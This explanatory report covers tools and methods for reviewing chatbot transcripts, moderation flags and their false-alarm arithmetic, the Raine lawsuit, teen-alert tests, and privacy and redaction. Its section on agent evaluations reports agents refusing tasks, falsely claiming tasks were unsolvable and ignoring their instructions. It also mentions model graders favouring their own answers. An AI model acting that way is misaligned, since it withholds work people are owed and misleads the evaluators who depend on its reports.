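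Deng and colleagues tested WildVis by looking for a journalist whom an earlier study had found using the chatbot to rewrite other people's articles. Searching for a phrase from that study returned one conversation, and clicking on the user's scrambled internet address brought up all 15 conversations the study had analysed. Searches like this work well when someone already has a phrase to look for. Its map of conversations is less suitable for finding harm, because it places each conversation by the user's first message alone. A chat that opens with homework and moves on to self-harm would appear among the homework chats. Deng and colleagues recommend using WildVis to explore conversations rather than to produce final counts.

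Docent, a tool from the AI research lab Transluce, uses a language model to read transcripts. When Transluce launched Docent in 2025, it reported that the tool had found software packages missing from a test of AI agents' hacking skills. Adding them raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%, so the original score partly reflected a fault in the test.

Transluce explains that in the current version of Docent, the user describes a question to a coding agent, which writes an "analysis plan". Some steps in the plan are database queries that select transcripts, and others send the results to a language model. For a sample of 100 transcripts, Docent calls the model once per transcript, then once more to sort all 100 answers by cause. Users can read and change the plan, and can require their approval before any reading step runs. Transluce previously recommended a separate assistant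 for refining rubrics, because model readers tend to take a rubric's wording too literally and apply it inconsistently. It now recommends editing the reading steps directly, which leaves more of that work to the user.

Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs built with the UK AI Security Institute, runs automatic checks called scanners. A scanner can match text patterns or ask a model a question about the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the software numbers the messages so that the model can refer to them in its explanation, and compares the scanner's answers with examples that people have labelled. *Transect* (2026) describes an addition to Scout that places the results of several scanners on one turn-by-turn timeline, from which a reviewer can jump to the original text. A reviewer can therefore use a model reader together with the synchronised view described in the previous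 section.

### What carries over from agents to users

Docent and Scout began as tools for evaluating agents. The UK AI Security Institute's best-known exercise in reading transcripts also began in agent evaluation. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking puzzles by agents based on nine models, an average of ten attempts per model at each puzzle. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

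The institute found that the agents' success rates often did not reflect their ability. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its supplier's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several gave up easily on difficult tasks and claimed in about 30% of their messages that the task was unsolvable. Two agents called a tool on fewer than half their turns, although their instructions required one on every turn. A success rate would count all of these as failures, without showing whether the agent lacked the ability or had not tried.

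The same lesson applies to companies with chatbots. If 15% of conversations end with a transfer to a human agent, a model reader can help separate refusals, failed lookups and misunderstandings, each of which needs a different repair. Companies can use the same rubrics, citations and human checks too. Scout can already import records from LangSmith, MLflow and other tools that developers use to log their products. However, Scout removes the assistant's instructions by default when it prepares a transcript for a model, and a reader can't judge whether a pharmacy's assistant followed its rules on medical advice without seeing those rules.

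The largest difference is that a test has a correct answer and a conversation with a user usually doesn't. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers used Docent and GPT-5 to read 2,184 agent transcripts, and could compare how often agents succeeded with and without a certain behaviour. A chatbot company rarely knows whether its user succeeded. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected 194 conversations together with users' notes on how things had turned out, and found failures in 45. Most of these failures made sense only when researchers read the transcript and the note together. One user had given up on the model's overcomplicated code and written it without help, which the chat alone didn't show. If a company asked a sample of users about the outcome, it could compare the model's labels with their answers.

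Users also have a claim to privacy that test agents lack, so some systems show staff only totals and summaries.

### How often models and people agree

Studies that compare model readers with people usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

The best results come from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of chats at Alibaba, compared a model's labels with human ones and found agreement (kappa) above 0.8 on every measure. Some of the model's errors came from reading too literally. One customer wrote "Hello" and asked why the red envelopes (a kind of digital voucher) didn't work. The model rated the message entirely neutral because of the polite greeting, but the human reader scored it differently.

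Agreement is lower when the label requires interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 passages from maths lessons between children and human tutors. The models had to identify why the child had gone wrong in each passage, or answer that there was too little evidence to tell. Their kappas with the agreed human answers ranged from 0.524 to 0.597, but the two human raters' kappa with each other was only 0.588 before they discussed the 29 passages on which they differed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports almost the same pattern for chatbots' responses to users who disagree with them, with a kappa of 0.52 between model and human and 0.54 between two humans.

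On tasks like these, a model reader is about as good as a second human reviewer, so it is useful for finding passages, but nobody should treat its labels as settled. Replacing a team of reviewers with one model also changes how errors spread. If the model applies an odd standard for bad advice, the error affects every conversation, not just the ones a single reviewer would have read.

Cohn and colleagues show that a company can't solve this by asking a second model either. Although their three models came from different companies (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), they agreed with one another far more (0.755 to 0.781) than with people. The models were too ready to conclude that a child had misunderstood a concept, and they sometimes offered a diagnosis where people found too little evidence for any. A newer model set to maximum reasoning effort scored 0.594, no better than the best of the original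 three. The study deliberately included many passages that are hard to classify, so agreement on ordinary ones may be higher.

Voice assistants show a similar gap. Singh and colleagues at the software company Sprinklr had people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score 242 conversations about shop orders and phone service. People and models gave fairly similar scores for how efficiently the assistant used its turns. On the two safety measures for the phone-service conversations, the human scores were three to six times the models' scores, while the two models' scores were mostly close to each other. The models also gave much higher scores than people did for whether the assistant achieved the user's goal after a speech recognition error. The ratios use one person's scores, but the safety gap held for all three human annotators. Both models are now old, so the exact numbers are probably a poor guide to how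 current models would score.

These findings weaken the evidence for the 79% figure for invisible failures. Potts and Sudhof read some conversations themselves to develop their categories, but they measured reliability by how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed. When both models read the transcripts, their kappa for the type of failure was 0.62. It rose to 0.84 when they instead received a list of signals, such as frustration, that models had already tagged in the conversation. Working from the same list was likely to increase their agreement, and any mistake in the list would have reached both models.

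A narrower worry is that a model will overlook the faults of the chatbot whose transcripts it reads. Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that graders sometimes favour their own answers or those of similar models. Potts and Sudhof argue that their reader models were far more capable than the chatbots in WildChat, which should make failures easier to detect. They acknowledge that a company monitoring its newest model in real time would not have this advantage. Using a reader from another supplier may reduce favouritism, but the results from the maths lessons suggest that it will still interpret transcripts in many of the same ways. The more dependable remedy is to check the reader against human labels, as *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) does when it compares its model annotator with the majority label.

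### Failures that nobody asked about

A model that checks transcripts against a rubric about double doses will not catch an assistant that invents opening hours. Critics of model readers see this as a basic weakness, since a company may most need to discover the failures it hasn't thought of.

Newer tools try to generate the questions as well. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a search in which a model notes the main failures in each transcript, groups them, and keeps dividing the groups until each is specific enough for a developer to act on. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between "scout" agents, which read a sample of traces and propose patterns, and "investigator" agents, which test each pattern against every trace and reject the patterns that don't hold up. The final report gives the frequency of each pattern and cites examples. On two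 of the study's sets of traces, an analysis took 48 minutes and cost $44 on average.

Manglik and colleagues tested whether such reports help by asking 12 professional engineers to improve the software around an AI agent that worked on spreadsheets. With the original software, the agent solved 27.0% of the test tasks. The six engineers who received a report from Insights Generator raised this to 57.4% on average, and the six who received one from a simpler system raised it to 43.2%. On a harder set of office tasks, with eight engineers in each group, neither report made much difference.

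Every engineer in the study had a report, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from having one. In a separate test without people, a coding agent that saw neither traces nor reports raised the success rate of a version of the spreadsheet software from about 0.42 to 0.78. With reports from Insights Generator, the rate reached 0.84. Much of the gain was apparently available to anyone who worked on the code, even without a report.

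Open-ended searches address the narrowness of rubrics well, but a scout can propose only patterns that occur in its sample and that it identifies as interesting. A failure that occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations will often be missing from that sample, just as it would often be missing from a sample read by a person.

### When people stop reading

The remaining worry is that the people who check the hits may rely too much on the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who use automated systems in aviation and monitoring tend to overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and sometimes follow its advice when it is wrong. A reviewer who sees a confident label and a highlighted passage may agree without checking further.

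*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested AI suggestions with 410 people who labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others worked alone. The suggestions did not make people faster. In the main experiment, people working alone took 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with suggestions took between 66 and 91 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. People with suggestions generally felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's.

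Schroeder and colleagues found that a model's measured performance rose significantly when they judged it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company will likewise overestimate how well its model reads transcripts if it lets reviewers see the model's label before they choose their own.

Help from a model can also improve human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection cases met a court's requirements. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a reviewer can check a claimed balance or address against the documents, while the theme of a conversation leaves more room for suggestion. Citations should therefore help most with factual questions, such as whether the assistant asked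 about blood thinners, and least with questions such as whether its tone was dismissive.

Model reviewers can also check less carefully when told that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checked financial summaries, 30% of which contained errors. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it missed none of the errors. When they told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per summary and missed 22.5% of the errors. The experiment involved only one model and no people, but it suggests that a rubric for a rare failure should not mention how rare the failure is.

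People can guard against both kinds of complacency by continuing to read some randomly chosen conversations with the labels hidden. A team that reads 60 a week will have read 3,000 after 50 weeks, which gives it a 95% chance of having seen a failure that affects 1 in 1,000 conversations, even if nobody had thought to put it in a rubric.

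## The case for storing safety flags with every message

A team can learn a lot about its chatbot by reading a sample of last week's conversations, but by then it may be too late to help a user who was in danger. Safety teams therefore want a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to check each message as it arrives and store the result with it. If someone writes about suicide, a flag can move that conversation to the top of the review queue within seconds, ahead of thousands about recipes and homework.

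The flag is useful again months later, when a family, a regulator or a court asks what the company's systems had detected and when. A score stored at the time answers that question, whereas running the old transcript through a classifier later would show only what the company could have detected. The record can also protect a company that acted well, because it shows how quickly someone opened the conversation. It can also show that a chatbot falsely told a user it had flagged their chat.

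Cost is hardly an obstacle. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the manual for a service that checks text and images for harmful content, explains how developers can have the model's reply arrive with safety scores for both it and the user's message. They can also send messages to the service separately for free.

### From a score to a flag

OpenAI's classifier has 13 categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Of the three self-harm categories, one is for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, another is for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to, and the third is for instructions and encouragement. The classifier gives each category a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that the content belongs there. A category is flagged when its score reaches a set threshold.

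The manual's example is a frame from a war film. It scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. The score for self-harm is about 0.001. The output doesn't include the thresholds, so a developer can infer only that the violence threshold is no higher than 0.86 and the graphic violence threshold is above 0.38.

A classifier can correctly flag violence in a film when nobody is in danger. The flag marks a topic, and a person still has to judge the risk. The score measures the classifier's confidence, not the severity of the case, so a crude joke about suicide could score higher than a quiet goodbye. A reviewer who sorts the queue by score will see the most plainly worded messages first, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

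A missing flag can be misleading. If a developer submits an image without text, OpenAI's service returns a score of 0 for every category that doesn't support images, such as harassment. If a check fails, the service can return an error instead of scores. A log that records both cases as "no flag" will make unchecked content look safe. The service doesn't classify audio, so a voice assistant's developer has to send it a transcript, and a transcription error may change the score.

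When an application shows a reply while the model is still generating it, the scores for the reply arrive only after the model has finished. By then, the user may have read or heard most of it, so the flag comes too late to stop the reply, though it can still alert a reviewer.

### What to store with the flag

The flag in the pharmacy log from the first section contains a time, a category, a score and the speaker whose turn it marks. An investigator would need more. A fuller record might look like this (the values are invented, and the pharmacy would need its own classifier, since OpenAI's has no category for medicines):

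| Field | Stored value | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Medication | The kind of risk |
| Score | 0.71 | The classifier's confidence |
| Threshold in force | 0.60 | Whether the score was high enough for a flag that day |
| Classifier version | Medication classifier, 4 October 2026 | Which program produced the score |
| Time | 14:02:07.350 | Whether the flag came before the assistant's reply |
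| Message | User's third turn | Who produced the flagged words |
| Action taken | Sent to review queue; a reviewer opened it at 09:15 the next day | How the company responded |

The log should record both the threshold and the classifier version. Suppose the supplier updates the classifier, and the same question about the tablets now scores 0.58. The threshold is still 0.60, so the question is no longer flagged, and the weekly count of medication flags may fall even though users are asking the same questions. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading its classifier and that rules based on scores may need recalibration. Developers can request either a dated version, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", or "omni-moderation-latest". The sample output in the manual gives only "omni-moderation-latest", which would be little help if a court wanted to know two years later which version had produced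 a score.

The log should also record whose message each flag marks. According to OpenAI, a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. An assistant that keeps urging a suicidal user to call a crisis line could therefore get many self-harm flags on its own replies. If the log doesn't separate these from flags on the user's messages, a reviewer could mistake the assistant's good conduct for harm.

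Finally, the company should store scores for messages that fall below the threshold. Otherwise it can't tell which messages scored just below the threshold and which scored far below it, and its engineers can't test other thresholds on past traffic.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose users send 1,000,000 messages, 500 of which express suicidal intent. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 450 correct flags and 9,995 false alarms. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 4.3% (450 of 10,445 flags). At two minutes per flag, people would need about 348 hours to review them all.

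The general formula is

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of all messages that truly belong to the category. Because prevalence here is only 0.05%, the false-alarm rate matters far more than one might expect. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 2,200 harmless messages.

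This also explains why a classifier can do well in a test and poorly in use. If one in five messages in a test set expressed suicidal intent, the same classifier would have a precision of about 96%. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the classifier's precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect classifier would score 1. OpenAI's scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, on public test data at its release in September 2024. The document doesn't give the share of test messages in each category, so a company can't use these scores to predict how many false alarms its reviewers would receive.

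The company has two obvious ways to cut the workload. It can raise the threshold, or it can send the flagged messages to a second, slower classifier before a person sees them. Suppose that a higher threshold lowers recall to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. Suppose also that a second classifier, working behind the original threshold, keeps 96% of the correct flags and removes 90% of the false alarms. The results would be:

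| Method | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Missed messages | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% | 50 | 348 |
| Higher threshold | 350 | 1,000 | 26% | 150 | 45 |
| Original threshold and second classifier | 432 | 1,000 | 30% | 68 | 48 |

The second classifier saves nearly as much time as the higher threshold and misses fewer than half as many messages. The company can use a slow, expensive model for this step because the model checks only about 1% of the traffic. But the advantage depends on giving the second classifier information the first one didn't have, such as the surrounding conversation. If it reads the same message and relies on the same words, it will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. The second classifier also can't recover the 50 messages that the first one missed.

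OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which matches the example's 500 in a million. It also estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users. With 100 such messages in a million, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 0.9%.

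These estimates are more than a year old, and OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably for such rare events. It acknowledges the same trade-off as in the example and accepts some false alarms to get useful recall. In a footnote, it compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate.

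Tuquero (2025), a journalist at the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, applied the 0.15% to OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week. Spending two minutes on each would take 40,000 hours, a full working week for 1,000 reviewers, not counting false alarms. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the group that reads such messages as tiny and unable to keep up.

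### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image in real time, and that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 allegedly scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with their son.

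If these figures are right, a review queue with a 90% threshold would have received only 23 of the user's 377 flagged messages (6%), but those would still have given a reviewer ample reason to open the conversation. The workload in the earlier example was based on a separate review for every flag, whereas a tool that groups flags by user could have presented all 377 as one case. This supports keeping the threshold fairly low and moving users with repeated flags up the queue.

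The last image Adam sent was a photograph of a noose, which scored 0% for self-harm, according to the complaint. If so, a lower threshold would not have flagged it, and a queue sorted by score would have placed the most urgent item in the whole history last.

The complaint treats the scores as proof of what OpenAI's systems had recorded, but the paragraphs with the counts don't explain how the family's lawyers obtained them. The Raines found the conversations by searching their son's devices, and a user's copy doesn't normally include safety scores. The lawyers may have run the messages through OpenAI's public moderation service afterwards. In that case, the figures would show what the classifier could detect, and the company's own records would still be needed to show what it detected at the time. The total also doesn't separate Adam's messages from ChatGPT's, which matters because the complaint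 counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam. Storing a flag with each message, along with the time, classifier version and speaker, would answer these questions.

The Raines also cite OpenAI documentation that lists the moderation service's accuracy for self-harm as up to 99.8%. Accuracy is the share of all messages, harmful and harmless, that a classifier labels correctly, and it is nearly useless for rare events. In the example of a million messages, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate, while the classifier that caught 450 of the 500 suicidal messages would be only 99.0% accurate.

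OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes a court filing in which the company called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Tuquero reports that OpenAI also says the lawsuit quotes the chats selectively, and that the company has given the court full transcripts under seal. These points do not cover the number of flags or what OpenAI did about them.

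A record of actions should show whether anyone followed up on a flag. Companies have a reason to dislike such records, because a flag that nobody followed up on is worse for them in court than no flag.

### Silence after explicit messages

A parent who links their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test of what triggers these alerts. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, published the results in October.

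Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account. They then posed as four teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The testers disclosed the problem explicitly from the first few exchanges, and the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but no alert arrived.

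The institute did receive four alerts during separate tests that ran for weeks. Before OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August, testers sent 990 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these called for crisis resources. One alert came three hours after the first crisis-level message, and another came three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, including 251 that called for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived within an hour of the testing on those topics. Neither gave the time of the conversation that had triggered it, so a parent wouldn't have known whether it had happened an hour or a week earlier.

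Alerts were also delayed in an earlier test. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that when Common Sense Media tried them in November 2025, they took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, and some never came.

The institute concludes that the alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of any one message. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert. But the accounts differed in other ways. Those that produced alerts were paid, whereas the new accounts were free. OpenAI also told the institute that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, an OpenAI spokesperson added that most of the tests may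 have started and finished before the alerts were active. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation but doesn't say how many accounts were in each group.

The test is therefore good evidence that parents can't count on an alert soon after they link an account, but weaker evidence about the cause. Repeating the test with free and paid accounts, all linked a day in advance, would show whether history affects the alerts.

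Even then, an outsider could not tell which step had failed. The classifier may have missed the messages, or the scores may have fallen below a threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese announcement of a similar alert for adults, describes how automated systems and trained reviewers assess the danger before OpenAI notifies a contact the user has chosen. If parent alerts work the same way, a reviewer may have dismissed the case or not reached it in time. OpenAI could find the answer in a few minutes if it had stored the score, the threshold and the action for each message.

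OpenAI has said it would rather send some false alarms than miss a real danger. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* quotes the company as saying it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. That policy requires a low threshold for alerts, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of an alert during an hour of explicit messages, unless the alerts were not yet active. The institute reports that some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes in its tests. Those apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT, so they can presumably check a larger share of conversations by hand.

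A missed alert can do more damage than having no alerts, because families may come to rely on alerts and take silence as a sign that all is well. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who take OpenAI's announcements at face value will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble.

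### What reviewers do with a flag on the screen

Reviewers can make the same mistake with the parts of a transcript that have no flags. indigo.ai's *Conversation Logs* describes the review screen in its chatbot-building software. The screen marks messages that triggered an automatic safety check, lists problems first in the results of other checks, and lets reviewers filter and sort conversations. These features save time when the flag is in the right place, but they also encourage reviewers to jump from flag to flag.

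In the pharmacy conversation, the flag is on the user's question about taking the tablets twice. The question is sensible, so a reviewer who read only that message might close the case and miss the dangerous part, which is the unflagged reply that the user cut off after "That is usually fine". A tool could reduce this risk by showing several turns on either side of each flagged message and requiring the reviewer to scroll through them before recording a decision.

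The score may also influence the decision. The previous section describes evidence that people rely too heavily on a model's labels. That evidence doesn't come from safety flags in chat logs, so it gives reason to expect the problem here but doesn't show how large it would be.

False alarms could push reviewers in the opposite direction. At a precision of 4.3%, about 22 of every 23 flags are wrong. Someone who has dismissed 60 flags in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly, even if it has a high score. Raising precision saves hours and may also help reviewers take each flag seriously.

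A company can measure both effects with its own staff. It could mix conversations that experts have already judged dangerous or harmless into the normal queue. All reviewers would see the same conversations, but only half would see the flags and scores. Some of the dangerous conversations should have no flag, or a flag on the wrong message. If reviewers who see the flags miss more of these conversations than reviewers who don't, the display is drawing attention away from the danger. The company could then keep the score in the record but hide it until the reviewer has made a first decision.

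## The case for keeping fewer records and letting fewer people read them

If a safety investigator can see in a log when a user wrote about suicide, so can anyone else who gets hold of it. Supporters of strict privacy limits therefore think better replay tools make this risk worse. They want companies to store fewer conversations, remove identifying details early and let only a few people read what is kept, each for a specific reason.

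People who want fewer records point out that users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs that they may have mentioned to nobody else, partly because no human seems to be listening. OpenAI made a similar argument when newspapers demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Its *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) called what users share "among the most sensitive information in your digital life". A replay tool lets a stranger search this material by topic, and stored safety flags would lead that stranger to conversations a user had during a crisis. With a voice assistant, the stranger may also hear family members who never agreed to be recorded.

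A company can't fully control what happens to its records. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet with more than a million log entries, including chat histories. Courts can also demand records. *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that if there were a lawsuit after a user shared their most sensitive information, "we could be required to produce that". A company may also change its policies or its owner. Deleting records protects users in all these cases, while access rules fail if staff break them or a court overrides them.

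Privacy may also help safety teams. Someone who expects a stranger to read the conversation may not mention suicidal thoughts, and then no classifier or reviewer can detect them.

### Project Lily

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (404 Media, 14 September) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the users' messages. The contractors sometimes read whole conversations, and their ratings help OpenAI make ChatGPT flatter users less and stop it from presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI told Cox it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the messages doubted that users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats.

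In a later account of Cox's report, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Constantin (2026) adds that reviewers can see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user above the message. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live. Even if software redacts a name from the message, the summary can help a reader work out who wrote it.

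Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that the contractors check for emojis, condescension and "AI-speak", while separate teams look for threats and self-harm. OpenAI therefore has to defend Project Lily as a way of improving the product, because the usual justification for reading private chats, that a reviewer might find someone in danger, doesn't apply.

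Cox also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reports that the company didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after the article appeared. According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, authorised staff and outside service providers may read users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve the models. The page also advises people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. OpenAI has therefore disclosed the practice, but few people read a help page before asking a chatbot about private matters such as their marriage.

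Users can opt out of only the last purpose, model improvement, either under "Data controls" in ChatGPT's settings or by choosing "do not train on my content" in OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that opting out applies to new conversations, so it doesn't withdraw old ones. If a user who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Temporary chats aren't used for training either, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from business accounts.

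A redacted copy of a chat can also remain after the user deletes the original. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons, or has already removed the identifying details and separated the chats from the user's account.

Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over human review of chats, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers, and Constantin reports that it limits this to users who have switched the setting on. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects may see some of it.

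Users of voice assistants had a similar surprise in 2019. That April, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to improve Alexa, partly by listening to recordings from users' homes. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS listened to more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings that had gone to contractors and found that 153 had begun without the wake phrase. Later that month, the Guardian reported that contractors who checked Siri's recordings for Apple regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Accidental recordings are worse for privacy than most chats because the people in them weren't talking to the assistant. Apple suspended the reviews and apologised. It later resumed them with its own employees and only with recordings from users who had opted in, which is a stricter rule than OpenAI applies to ChatGPT.

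### What redaction misses and what it removes

Redaction is the least disruptive remedy because reviewers can keep reading conversations. OpenAI released a general version of its redaction software, Privacy Filter, in April 2026 and uses an adapted version itself. According to OpenAI's announcement, a small language model labels each piece of text as ordinary or as part of one of eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then replace these details with placeholders.

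On a public benchmark of invented text, the general version had a recall of 98% and a precision of 94%. Even at that recall, if a conversation contains five identifying details and the software has a 98% chance of finding each one independently, the chance that it finds all five is 0.98 to the power of 5, or about 90%. Roughly one conversation in ten would still reveal at least one identifying detail, so a contractor who read 50 conversations a day would see about five such conversations.

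The software does worse when the text gives few clues about what a detail is. The model card for Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests on short invented passages in English. Recall was 86% when a clue such as "This is my home landline number" came just before the detail, 71% when the clue came just after it, and 58% when there was no clue. For phone numbers, recall fell from 92% with a clue in front to 32% without one. In conversations, users often answer a question with a bare number, so the clue is in the assistant's question. A company should therefore run the software on the whole conversation rather than on each message separately.

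Voice transcripts bring another difficulty because speech recognition may write a phone number as words ("two six eight"). In a test with numbers written this way, recall was 67%. In another test, recall was 93% for Portuguese but 80% for Hausa.

These figures don't measure the version that OpenAI uses internally, which may be considerably better. On a set of invented medical and legal questions, a modest amount of extra training raised the software's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.96. But no version of this method removes the story a user tells. If a user writes that she is the only vet on a small island and is leaving the harbour master, a neighbour could identify her without a name. According to OpenAI's card, the software often keeps context that isn't strongly linked to a person.

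The software also removes details that reviewers need. In the announcement's sample email, it masks the date of a product launch along with the sender's name and phone number. The model card defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, such as a date of birth, so masking the launch date in OpenAI's own example appears to be a mistake. This hardly matters in a planning email, but it could in a medical conversation. If a user told the pharmacy assistant that she took two tablets on the 3rd and two more on the 4th, masking both dates would leave a reviewer unable to tell whether she had taken a double dose. OpenAI warns that excess redaction can remove context needed for review or auditing. The newspapers suing the company received a first batch of conversations that a judge called unusable for a similar reason.

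Redacting sound is harder because the tool has to find the spoken name in the transcript, look up when each word started and ended, and mute that stretch of the recording. If speech recognition misheard the name, the tool may miss it and leave it audible. The tool should replace the name with silence of the same length, because cutting it out would shift everything after it and spoil the measurements of response gaps. The speaker's voice can also identify them. Software can disguise the voice by changing its pitch and other qualities, but reviewers then lose some of the evidence of whether the speaker was frightened or drunk.

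### Shorter storage and narrower access

Deleting records early protects users from leaks and later demands for their data, and it removes details that redaction missed. How much useful evidence is lost depends on how quickly people notice problems. LiveKit's 30-day limit is long enough for most engineering work, since a team will usually notice a slow component within a few days, but it's too short for many complaints and nearly all lawsuits. In the Raine case, flagged messages allegedly rose over about four months, up to April 2025. If OpenAI had deleted everything after 30 days, an investigator in April would have seen the high number of flagged messages but not the increase.

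A company could delete transcripts and audio after 30 days but keep the times, flags and actions for longer. Reviewers could then still see an increase in flags, but they couldn't check whether the flags were right. The remaining record would still be sensitive, because a list of self-harm flags beside an account number is health information even without the messages.

Leaving recording off by default, as LiveKit did at launch, avoids creating recordings that someone could leak or demand. But an engineer who turns recording on after a complaint has no recording of the failure that prompted it, and a rare fault may not recur for weeks. The company could record a small random share of sessions from users who have agreed, but those users may talk to the assistant about different things from those who refuse.

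Access control lets a company keep a record while limiting who can open it. With role-based access, what people can see depends on their job. The pharmacy could divide its records like this:

| Reader | What they can open | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Times, errors and tool calls, without words or sound | A misheard word that caused the failure |
| Quality reviewer | Redacted transcript | Tone of voice, and details the software masked by mistake |
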